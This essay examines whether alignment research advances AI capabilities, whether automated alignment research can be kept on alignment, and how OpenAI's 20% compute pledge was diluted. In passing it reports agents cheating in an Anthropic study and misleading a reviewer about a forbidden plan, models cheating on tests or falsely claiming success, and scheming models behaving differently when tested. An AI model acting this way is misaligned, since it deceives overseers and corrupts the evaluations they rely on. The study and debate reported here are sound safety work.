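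He would instead sort research by two properties that people can see in advance. One is whether it concerns a model's average performance or its worst behaviour, which may be rare and hard to find. Ordinary engineering seldom deals with worst cases unless somebody makes them a priority, as software companies have learned from security. The other is whether the research seeks to understand a model's cognition, rather than describe its behaviour or just make it work. His examples form a grid:

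| | Average case | Between the two | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

AI control means limiting the harm an untrustworthy model could do, and agent foundations is the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. Ngo uses "alignment research" for work near the bottom right and "capabilities research" for work near the top left.

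The grid puts RLHF next to scaling, which fits RLHF's history. The jailbreak results also fit the grid, since those tests concern worst cases and didn't track capabilities. But mechanistic interpretability is one step from the alignment corner, and it still informed H3. Ngo notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept its agent foundations work secret because it thought the work might advance capabilities. A place near the alignment corner may be a good reason to expect research to help alignment, but it is weaker evidence that the research will do little for capabilities.

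One commenter preferred to define alignment research as work whose main goal is to make AI aligned. Ngo replied that this definition would include training a frontier model in order to study its alignment. The definition would also include RLHF, given why Christiano worked on it, so it would not have helped anyone foresee RLHF's spillover into capabilities.

### The case for welcoming spillover

Some alignment researchers think it is good for alignment research to improve capabilities, because companies readily adopt methods that make their products better and have little reason to adopt ones that make them worse. On this view, RLHF is a success because even developers that care little about alignment use it to stay competitive. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its alignment training improved the capabilities of its large models, which amounts to a negative alignment tax. Supporters compare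 this with solar power, whose price fell from about $100 a watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, so that people with no interest in the climate now buy it.

A real objection to treating capabilities spillover purely as a harm is that it can give developers a reason to adopt an alignment technique. A technique that no lab uses does nothing to align the systems labs build. If a modest commercial benefit leads every developer to adopt a technique, it could improve alignment much more than one with less spillover that is published but never used.

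But customers reward only the parts of alignment they notice. They can tell when a chatbot ignores an instruction, but they are much less likely to detect a model that behaves well only while people can check its behavior. A commenter in another discussion compared such systems to highly capable sociopaths, who could be very profitable to employ until they saw a chance to pursue their own interests. Supporters of the commercial case concede that today's profitable techniques are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligence.

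Alignment researchers also have less reason to work on profitable techniques, because companies will probably develop these without them, and the researchers would only speed that up. The argument for spillover is therefore most convincing for techniques that companies would use but wouldn't have invented soon, which is roughly what Christiano claims for RLHF. The argument is also easy to abuse. If governments subsidise alignment research because it is good for business, as some supporters propose, companies will have a reason to relabel ordinary product development as alignment research.

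### What people could see beforehand

It was predictable that RLHF would make language models easier to sell, because it trains them to produce what people prefer, and people pay for what they prefer. Christiano's critic had been arguing for about two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. As the critic recalled it, Christiano had answered that if the commercial effect were so large, capabilities researchers would already have been working on RLHF. Someone could say the same about any neglected technique, and the later rush to adopt RLHF is a reason to distrust that argument.

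The size of the effect was much harder to foresee. Even the critic raised their estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after seeing how quickly it gained users. Christiano misjudged the benefit, because he had expected debate and related methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they needed. He considered this the strongest argument against the value of his early start, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked at smaller scale.

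The subject of the interpretability work was a clue that it might advance capabilities. Learning from examples in a prompt is itself a capability, so a designer can learn from an explanation of how transformers do it what any replacement must be able to do. One critic of the field suggests that researchers ask themselves who will cite their work. In 2022, researchers studying induction heads could reasonably have guessed "people designing new architectures", but nobody could have known which design would draw on the finding or whether that design would last.

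Researchers can also measure some spillover between finishing a project and publishing it. One proposal is to test a model with and without a new technique, on both a safety metric and general capabilities benchmarks. This test would probably have shown much of RLHF's effect on usefulness, if the benchmarks had included the kind of conversation customers wanted. It would have missed the influence of induction heads research on H3, because that research explained how existing models work and produced no improved model to test.

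## Whether automated research can be directed to alignment

People did the research behind RLHF and H3, but Leike wants AI systems to do most future alignment research. His plan works only if automation helps alignment research more than it helps capabilities research. In his 2023 interview with AXRP, he explained how his team at OpenAI planned to achieve this.

### Two kinds of task

Leike divided alignment work into two kinds. One is ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as coding and running experiments, which he expected AI to become very good at regardless of what his team did. The other is deciding what alignment work to do, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight, how to make progress on interpretability, or what a team should try next after finishing a paper. Leike thought his team could favour alignment by working out how to automate these decisions.

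He himself raised the objection that, if alignment research resembles machine-learning research as closely as he had said, there might be little left to automate once AI does the engineering. He answered, much as in his December post, that better decisions would make a very large difference because alignment is so unsettled.

The work that AI can't do also limits how fast a field moves. If AI does a share *s* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, the field moves 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, which would multiply output by 100 or 1,000.

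Automating only the engineering would do much less, and it might help capabilities more than alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that engineering makes up 80% of capabilities research but only 60% of alignment research. Automating it would then make capabilities research 5 times as fast and alignment research 2.5 times as fast. If deciding what to do is an unusually large part of alignment research, as Leike believes, a tool that only runs experiments will leave alignment further behind.

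It is less obvious how to train AI to make research decisions. Leike proposed small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a new paper and suggesting the next experiment. Developers could reward suggestions that researchers judge better than their own ideas, without waiting years to learn whether the project succeeded. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, doubted that anyone could choose the next experiment well without thinking about the whole problem. Leike replied that developers could put the broader goals in the prompt. Either way, the system learns from what researchers approve of, so it can also learn their mistakes.

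### Whether equal help favours the smaller field

Leike also told AXRP that if automation helps alignment and capabilities researchers equally, alignment gains "a lot more because it's a smaller community".

Whether this is right depends on what "equally" means. Take the same illustrative rates as before, with alignment advancing by 5 points a year, capabilities by 20, and danger arriving when capabilities reach 100. If automation makes alignment research *m* times as fast and capabilities research *n* times as fast, alignment at the moment of danger is

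5*m* × 100/(20*n*) = 25 × *m*/*n*

If both rates double, *m* and *n* are equal, so alignment stays at 25, as it did when both rates tripled. If automation instead adds 20 points a year to each field, alignment research becomes 5 times as fast while capabilities research doubles, and alignment reaches 62.5.

| | Alignment per year | Capabilities per year | Danger arrives after | Alignment at that point |
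|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 5 | 20 | 5 years | 25 |
| Both rates double | 10 | 40 | 2.5 years | 25 |
| Each field gains 20 points a year | 25 | 40 | 2.5 years | 62.5 |
| AI does only the engineering | 12.5 | 100 | 1 year | 12.5 |

Leike's conclusion requires the two fields to gain equal amounts. A tool that every researcher uses won't normally produce equal gains. If each researcher gets one AI assistant, and capabilities has four times as many researchers, capabilities gets four times as many assistants. Somebody would have to give alignment as much AI labour as capabilities, even though alignment has fewer researchers.

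Alignment doesn't need quite that much to come out ahead. If a unit of AI labour adds as many points in one field as in the other, alignment needs more than a fifth of the new labour, because it already accounts for a fifth of the combined progress. Whatever the field's size, whoever controls the AI labour still has to decide to send even that fifth to alignment, and the critic of OpenAI's six steps doubted the company would make that decision.

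A better argument for the smaller field builds on Leike's point that capabilities depend more on computing power than on research. He noted in the same interview that large training runs usually take months, so extra labour may speed up capabilities research less. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), notes that alignment experiments often need much less compute than capabilities experiments. If doubling the labour in both fields raised alignment's rate by 80% and capabilities' rate by only 40%, alignment would reach about 32 instead of 25.

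Carlsmith adds that alignment could lose this advantage if the usual way of training large models turned out to make them untrustworthy. Researchers might then have to try many other ways of training them from scratch, which would need a great deal of compute. The advantage also disappears if AI can do the thinking in alignment research less reliably than in capabilities research.

### What automated researchers have done so far

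In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, published a test of automated alignment researchers, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train bad behaviour out of small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They chose ten kinds of failure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
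- obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- prompt injection, or following instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results on a forum. The agents couldn't train the model to copy a stronger one.

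Chen and colleagues scored each method on each benchmark by the fraction of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth scored zero overall. They also hid one benchmark from the agents to check that the behaviour had really changed.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit in which another AI invents new situations to provoke that behaviour.

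For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the people.

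This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. The people had up to eight hours to submit an idea and couldn't change it after seeing how it did, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is probably luck. Chen and colleagues also don't treat it as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence that people could choose the benchmarks, agents could find promising methods, and people could then refine those methods.

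Another of their experiments is more relevant to Leike's second kind of task. They started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose the direction in 30 others. The two groups reached similar scores, so an experienced researcher's suggestion made no measurable difference. But people had already picked the failures, defined them and checked the benchmarks. The agents only had to choose a method, and they mostly followed the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published approach. When the researchers required novelty, the winning method did much better than the usual one in the Petri audit for power seeking but worse in the audit for sycophancy.

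### What the capability check measured

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. But each benchmark had only 200 to 300 questions, so the check would normally reject a method only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points, and it could miss quite large losses. The winning methods reduced the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and still passed. Some of the alignment gains may therefore have come with a substantial alignment tax.

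The check also tested only for losses in capability. A method that made the model much more capable would have passed, so passing is no evidence of low spillover. The scores give little sign that these methods made the models more capable overall, but the system that found them could be much more useful to a capabilities team than the methods are. Little in the system is specific to alignment apart from the benchmarks and the survey. A company could give the agents coding benchmarks instead and have them search for ways to make a model better at programming.

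The method may also work on models closer to the ones companies sell. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and over 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already had some training with alignment-related data, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

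A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main experiments. Most of those agents had retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the winning methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

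The study is good evidence that AI can speed up alignment research when people already know what the problem is and how to measure it. It doesn't show how much of alignment research is like that. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an AI has worked for days, so studying them would take many long runs. They worry that this will make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

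### Research that is hard to check

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, think much of the important work has no clear standard of success. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such tasks "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The researchers are concerned with fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge.

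They expect fuzzy tasks to be especially common in alignment. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run a benchmark, change the training and try again. An alignment researcher can't safely find out whether a model will do something harmful once people rely on it by deploying it and waiting. The researcher has to study weaker models, run artificial tests or examine the model's internal workings, and then judge what the results imply about the model's behavior in real use.

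Somebody also has to combine the results into an overall estimate of whether the next model is safe, and they can do this badly even if every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues focus on the chance that the model is "scheming", meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

Suppose ten tests would each miss a scheming model half the time. If the tests fail independently, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. But suppose all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every test useless. Then all ten will miss the model about one time in ten. Treating the tests as independent would underestimate that chance a hundredfold, even if each test was carried out correctly.

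People make errors like this too, but Bowkis and colleagues think errors will be harder to catch in research done by AI. If developers train AI to produce research that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, it might put the word "scheming" in the name of a file used to test for scheming, which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

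Current models already produce misleading work, though people often catch it. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time.

Consistent mistakes by reviewers are a serious problem for Leike's view that checking research is easier than doing it. He may well be right about most papers, but AI training also depends on whether reviewers' mistakes are random. Random mistakes partly cancel out when many people review the work. If reviewers consistently prefer one kind of wrong answer, more reviews will only teach the AI to produce it more reliably.

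Other sciences have recovered from this kind of error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, and physicists abandoned the idea after later experiments and theory. But in alignment, if a company releases a dangerous model because of an overconfident safety assessment, the harm may come before anyone finds the mistake.

### When the most direct test is unsafe

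*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Charlie Griffin, 2026) explains why this affects alignment more than capabilities. Researchers usually have to trade the directness of a test against its safety. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but the drug may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the result may not hold for people.

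Capabilities researchers can often get fairly direct and safe feedback. They can see whether a benchmark score goes up or a product makes money. They can eventually answer even a vague question, such as whether a research idea is any good, by measuring the idea's effect on performance. The equivalent direct test for the alignment of a superintelligence would be to release it and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Griffin accepts that capabilities research may produce a dangerous system, but argues that measuring whether the research worked usually isn't the dangerous part.

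If he is right, automation will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research wherever alignment results are unsafe to check. The Anthropic results are compatible with this, because the models in the main experiments were small and an agent could repeatedly provoke deception or power seeking in them without hurting anyone. Alignment's disadvantage would grow as models become more dangerous. Alignment research could therefore gain a great deal from automation now and still fall behind shortly before models become dangerous, which is when the break-even ratio depends most on the two rates.

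Griffin also warns against taking relative speed too literally, because there is no exact way to compare progress in alignment and capabilities. The goal is for people to know how to align systems of a given capability by the time those systems exist. He thinks a lot depends on whether researchers can find alignment tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback.

### Using experiments to improve the checking

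Carlsmith is more hopeful that automated research can be directed to alignment, because he thinks much of alignment research is ordinary experimental science. He distinguishes this science from work that people judge by a single number and from conceptual research, which they can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples of conceptual research outside AI are philosophy and predicting the distant future, where people have a poor record of reaching agreement.

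Much alignment research has more in common with biology than with philosophy. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. People can disagree about why that happened, but their explanations lead to predictions that others can test. Alignment researchers also have advantages that most scientists lack, because they can inspect and alter any part of a model and repeat experiments at computer speed.

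Besides improving metrics, capabilities researchers have to interpret results and decide which experiments deserve the compute. Carlsmith therefore expects some of the difficulties in automating alignment research to slow the automation of capabilities research too, and he expects companies to spend heavily on solving them.

He doesn't find this entirely reassuring. If an AI misleads its developers about capabilities, they may lose a training run and start again, whereas a mistake about safety could be permanent. Companies may also automate capabilities research long before they automate sciences like biology, so the solutions could come too late for alignment.

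Carlsmith proposes automating experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of checking research that is harder to evaluate. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then have physicists from other fields try to reproduce them with the AI's help. If the physicists succeeded, their method would have let them get correct answers in a subject they couldn't judge unaided. Researchers could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether people find more of them with AI assistance.

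In an interview with AXRP, Leike described a similar test. Researchers plant a flaw in a piece of work and train a model to tell the flawed version from the original. They then ask the model for an ordinary critique and see whether it mentions the flaw. If the model can detect many flaws that its critiques leave out, people shouldn't rely on the critiques.

Bowkis and colleagues propose very similar experiments, including tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. They differ from Carlsmith mainly in how much confidence they expect such tests to justify. A method may work whenever somebody knows the answer and still fail when nobody does, and finding out for sure would require judging the tasks that people can't judge. They also point out that current proposals for scalable oversight break a question into smaller ones but lack a good way to combine uncertain answers that depend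 on one another.

Carlsmith acknowledges much of this. He doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if they watched AIs debate it. He also thinks a scheming AI could defeat some of the experiments by behaving differently in them.

Carlsmith and the Institute's researchers reach different conclusions, but both expect AI to do a great deal of useful experimental work, and both recognise that somebody has to turn the results into a judgment about risk. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that people can build a good automated alignment researcher without major conceptual advances that they can't test, but he expects a safe superintelligence to need more conceptual work.

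Carlsmith's proposal is reasonable, but it takes several steps, and capabilities research may not need as many. Alignment researchers would have to automate experiments, use them to get better at checking conceptual work, and then automate that work too. If companies use the same AI to make rapid progress on capabilities in the meantime, the last step may come too late. Carlsmith accepts this, and considers restraint on capabilities extremely important even if alignment research can be automated.

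### Making AI better at conceptual reasoning

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, propose deliberately making AI better at conceptual work rather than waiting for it to improve. They expect people to hand almost all safety research and strategy over to AI at some point, possibly in a hurry. AI companies have good reasons to make AI better at programming and machine-learning research, but may neglect the judgment needed for confusing questions that experiments can't settle. Greenblatt and Stastny want AI to become capable of all safety work earlier relative to when it acquires more dangerous abilities.

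People who want AI to become good at conceptual work sooner have two main reasons. First, they could hand safety research to a system that is less capable in other respects. Such a system would be less likely to be scheming undetected, particularly if it is weak at complicated reasoning that people can't observe. Second, it would have more time to work before other risks arrived.

Greenblatt and Stastny don't think the AI has to resolve every dispute among alignment researchers. They guess that many thoughtful people in the field, despite disagreeing a great deal, have good enough judgment for the job. They suggest that poor choices might make the work five times slower without making it fail. But a slowdown of that size would still be harmful if capabilities research didn't slow down too.

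The effect of better conceptual reasoning depends on which field it speeds up more. Starting from the earlier rates, if it makes alignment research 50% faster and capabilities research 10% faster, alignment reaches about 34. If it makes both 50% faster, alignment stays at 25 and danger arrives 20 months sooner, which hurts any work that needs calendar time. Greenblatt and Stastny acknowledge that some general acceleration may be unavoidable, but they are much less enthusiastic about making AI more useful in general, because that would clearly speed up AI progress.

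### What the Conceptual Reasoning Index shows

Researchers at Redwood and Anthropic have since started to measure the skill. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe an index made up of three benchmarks:

- A test of judging arguments counts for 60%. Models rate objections to positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and score well if their ratings match those of experts.
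- A test of consistency counts for 20%. A model that thinks two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone loses points.
- A multiple-choice test on decision theory counts for 20%. It mostly concerns situations in which somebody can predict what the model will do, or in which the model has to deal with copies of itself.

Because experts don't fully agree, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal model would score only about 85 on judging arguments. That puts the realistic maximum for the whole index at about 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. The leading companies' scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues saw no sign of a slowdown.

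That steady rise counts somewhat against the claim that companies neglect conceptual reasoning. If the skill keeps improving as companies make better general models, a special effort may only make it improve slightly sooner. But the skill differs from general ability. Anthropic, Meta and Google each had a model that outscored the company's other models on many outside benchmarks but not on this index.

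The index also relies heavily on one researcher, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the arguments, though others independently rated some of them and mostly agreed. It doesn't yet measure how well models produce their own arguments, which is closer to what an automated alignment researcher would have to do.

### The objection that capabilities would benefit too

Critics of the plan argue that poor judgment also holds back capabilities research. Someone running a capabilities team also has to decide which confusing result to pursue and which plan is likely to fail. An AI that reasons better without clear feedback would help with both kinds of research. The critics concede that philosophy in the narrow sense is probably less useful for capabilities research, but doubt that anyone can improve it without improving reasoning more generally.

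The critics' main example is the discovery that language models often answer better when prompted to think step by step. The technique worked on many kinds of problem and encouraged the development of today's reasoning models, though it had looked like a harmless way to get more out of existing models. One critic would reconsider if somebody showed that a method with no wider use could improve a narrow skill.

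The critics also see a tension in some people's optimism that a small team can make fast progress on conceptual reasoning because companies have badly neglected it. If conceptual reasoning and capabilities research take similar skills, the same team could well discover something that speeds up capabilities.

This is a strong objection to broad training in reasoning, but it doesn't show that every such project is harmful. Some overlap is acceptable as long as alignment research speeds up by a larger percentage than capabilities research does. Researchers could train a model on conceptual problems and measure how much better it gets at alignment research and at machine-learning research. The Conceptual Reasoning Index measures neither directly, so a higher score can't settle the dispute.

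Even a large improvement in alignment research would help only if people could trust the AI doing it. The critics think trust is the harder problem and would rather work on it. A model that still flatters its users or ignores its instructions can write a clever argument for the wrong safety plan. Greenblatt and Stastny agree that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty, but in their post they mostly assume that other work will handle it.

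The hoped-for benefit also depends on what the company does with the improvement. If models gain conceptual skill early, a careful company can stop at a weaker model and use the time saved to check it. A company that trains the most capable model it can by a fixed date will instead get the same dangerous abilities on the same day, in a model that is also better at planning and arguing.

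## Whether researchers and laboratories keep to the choice on their own

An automated researcher helps alignment only as long as the people in charge keep using it for alignment. A single researcher can stick to that choice fairly easily but has little control over how the results are used, while a laboratory has much more control but also stronger reasons to change its mind.

### What one researcher controls

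A researcher can pick a project, drop it if it starts to look dangerous, and often decide whether to publish. But withholding a result also prevents other alignment researchers from building on it. Withholding achieves less inside a frontier laboratory, where the colleagues who train the next model may hear about the finding long before a journal would publish it. After publication, the researcher can't control how the result is used. For example, the researchers who described induction heads couldn't have stopped anyone from using their work to design H3.

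Lower pay also makes the choice harder to keep. A 2023 calculation put a graduate student's stipend at $35,000 a year and an entry-level software salary at $123,000, a difference of $440,000 over five years. By the same calculation, alignment research is worth $16,250 to someone who cares only about their own survival, values their life at $6.5 million, and has a 5% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. Nearly all the benefit goes to other people, so those who do the work anyway must have other reasons, such as concern for others or interest in the problem.

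Researchers can also drift from alignment towards capabilities work without noticing. Capabilities results earn recognition quickly because it is easy to test whether a model has become more capable, while there is no agreed way to recognise a good alignment result. The two kinds of work overlap, so someone can move towards the better-rewarded kind and still call it alignment.

### Whether someone else would do it anyway

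People who take capabilities jobs often argue that they are replaceable, meaning that somebody else would have done the work. This is sometimes correct. Suppose a laboratory has ten places and twelve equally good applicants. If one or two of them turn the job down, the laboratory still fills every place, but each further refusal leaves a place empty. An applicant who doesn't know how many others will refuse can't be sure of being replaceable. If all twelve assume they are replaceable and none refuses, the laboratory fills all ten places.

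If someone else would fill a capabilities job anyway, that is a better reason to choose alignment than to choose capabilities. A person whom a capabilities team could easily replace may be much harder to replace on an alignment team, because far fewer people do alignment work. The replacement in the capabilities job would also produce its benefits as well as its harms. Someone might still claim that they would do the job more safely than their replacement, but that would need separate evidence about those two people.

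Discoveries are replaceable too, but publishing one that others were about to make still has some spillover, because it frees them to work on something else. If this spillover adds 1 point to capabilities, publishing is worthwhile only if it adds more than 0.25 points to alignment, using the earlier break-even ratio of 0.25.

The argument that a project's side effects were about to happen anyway fails if nobody else would have done the project for years. Alignment researchers are especially likely to choose such projects, because many of them deliberately look for neglected problems.

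### Why a laboratory's priorities drift

The critic who broke OpenAI's plan into six steps gave several reasons to expect a laboratory to use AI assistants mainly for capabilities research. Competition was one, but the others would apply even to a company with no rivals close behind.

Most of the staff and money are already in capabilities. A new assistant is useful to whoever has experiments to run and the budget to run them, so most of its work will go to capabilities unless somebody intervenes. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding against alignment.

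The critic also expected people to justify capabilities work as a way of helping alignment. A well-meaning researcher might say that the current model doubles the speed of alignment research and a slightly bigger one would make it ten times as fast. This isn't necessarily a bad argument. Suppose alignment advances 5 points a year and capabilities 20, as before, and capabilities have reached 60 of the 100 points at which AI becomes dangerous. If the company uses the current model only for alignment, it has two years left and adds 20 points of alignment. If it builds the better model when capabilities reach 80, it adds 10 points in the first year and 50 in the second, for a total of 60.

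But suppose the capabilities teams also use each model and get the same speed-up. The remaining 40 points of capabilities then come with 10 points of alignment whichever model the company uses, and the better model only makes danger arrive sooner. The case for building it therefore depends on the company keeping it for alignment, which the critic doubted. The reasoning can also be repeated indefinitely, since someone at 80 points can use it to justify building a model at 90.

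The critic's remaining reason was that useful systems create pressure to deploy them. A model that can do a lot for alignment could probably also help cure diseases or develop cheaper energy, and the people who would benefit have a good case for releasing and improving it. Products with less social value create this pressure too. OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before launch, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024).

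### Whether companies would turn AI labour to alignment

In 2025 another critic argued more bluntly that AI companies already have plenty of human-level intelligence in their employees, and assign only a small minority of it to alignment. The critic doubted that companies unwilling to move most of their human researchers to alignment would move most of their human-level AIs to it. A company might answer that today's models aren't dangerous and that it will switch when they are. The critic would find this easier to believe if companies were already giving up some capabilities progress for safety.

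How a company divides its computing power is better evidence of what it will do with AI labour than how it assigns its employees. Turning a chip designer into an alignment researcher takes time, whereas a company can reassign an AI agent by changing its instructions, just as it can already reassign chips whenever it likes.

Some people who replied thought alignment might not need most of the labour. One imagined a company that keeps spending 5% of its resources on alignment as AI takes over the research. Alignment would then speed up along with capabilities, and would speed up more if a shortage of compute held capabilities back. Without such a shortage, alignment stays at 25 points in the simple model, so the reply is right only if 25 points is enough. The critic accepted that 5% might be enough but thought it probably wouldn't be.

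The advantage is uncertain because some safety research needs a great deal of compute. Anthropic's researchers have written that finding every feature in a model (roughly, every concept it represents) with their current method would take much more compute than training the model did.

Others hoped that customers would pay for alignment, for example in agents that resist prompt injection. But a commenter warned that a company might fund alignment only when misalignment is visibly getting in its way. Such a company would always spend something on alignment, but nothing on problems that hadn't shown up yet.

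### Plans that depend on stopping

Even a company that sincerely wants to put alignment first has to organise itself to do it. In 2023 a manager at a small technology organisation said that each time such a company's AI became more capable, somebody with authority would have to ask whether the next version was safe to run, and that an indefinite pause would have to be a real possibility.

The manager expected this to go wrong in ordinary ways. The warning signs may be subtle, and people are slow to notice things that would ruin their plans. Employees who don't believe in the danger will work around procedures that slow them down. During a pause, a manager with no work to assign may let people choose their own projects, which could easily be capabilities work. Researchers who disagree with the pause can also resign and do the same work elsewhere.

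Organisations in other industries have become very reliable, but it takes time. Nuclear aircraft carriers have very few serious accidents, even though their crews include many teenagers with a few months' training. A hospital group in Iowa reported a large fall in serious safety events, but this took eight years, even though everyone in medicine already agrees on the need to avoid killing patients. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses have strict rules, yet one commenter passed on an account of staff who put off changing the filters in their protective suits because nothing had gone wrong.

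The manager thought a company would have to make this one of its top three priorities, and had the impression, from conversations rather than a survey, that people at AI companies put it somewhere in their top seven. OpenAI made a much more specific commitment the same year, and its outcome can be traced.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI announced a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", spread over four years, for work on aligning superintelligence. It called the team its main bet but said it expected many other teams to contribute.

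Less than a year later the team no longer existed. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set the team's budget every quarter, as it did for other teams, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for more chips between budgets. The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

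Four people who had worked on or closely with the team later put its share of the company's compute at 1–2%, according to extracts from the New Yorker in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #16*. One researcher said most of it was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Researchers believed the company was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

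The pledge was so vague that a breach would be hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year. The wording also covered only compute that OpenAI already had in July 2023, so giving the team old chips didn't obviously violate it.

Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge in full, alignment's share of its compute would have shrunk quickly. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, the pledged fifth of its July 2023 compute would have been about 7% of the total a year later, 2% after two years and less than 1% after three.

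Most of Kahn's sources said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. One source said the problems had been there from the start. If the majority are right, the commitment depended heavily on one person's standing in the company, even though OpenAI had announced it publicly.

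Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining members, about 25 people, and Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company was merging the team's work into its wider research. That August, Fortune (2024) listed eight more safety researchers who had left, including John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. Leike, Schulman and Wu were the three people who had presented OpenAI's alignment plan in 2022. Fortune reported in October that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months.

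Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, so the field kept some of what OpenAI lost. They could keep to their choice of research by changing employers, but they couldn't take OpenAI's chips with them or make the company keep to the same choice.

### How the pledge changed

In the summer of 2024 five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to keep the promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), and that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated this in a post, where the promise became "at least 20%" for "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024).

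OpenAI had some basis for saying that the pledge was never for one team, since the announcement mentioned contributions from others. But the announcement promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. If the 20% could include testing and safeguards for products, OpenAI could meet it with work it would have to do anyway. The company's chief technology officer had also reportedly called the commitment unrealistic, which makes it hard to see how the company could have been upholding it.

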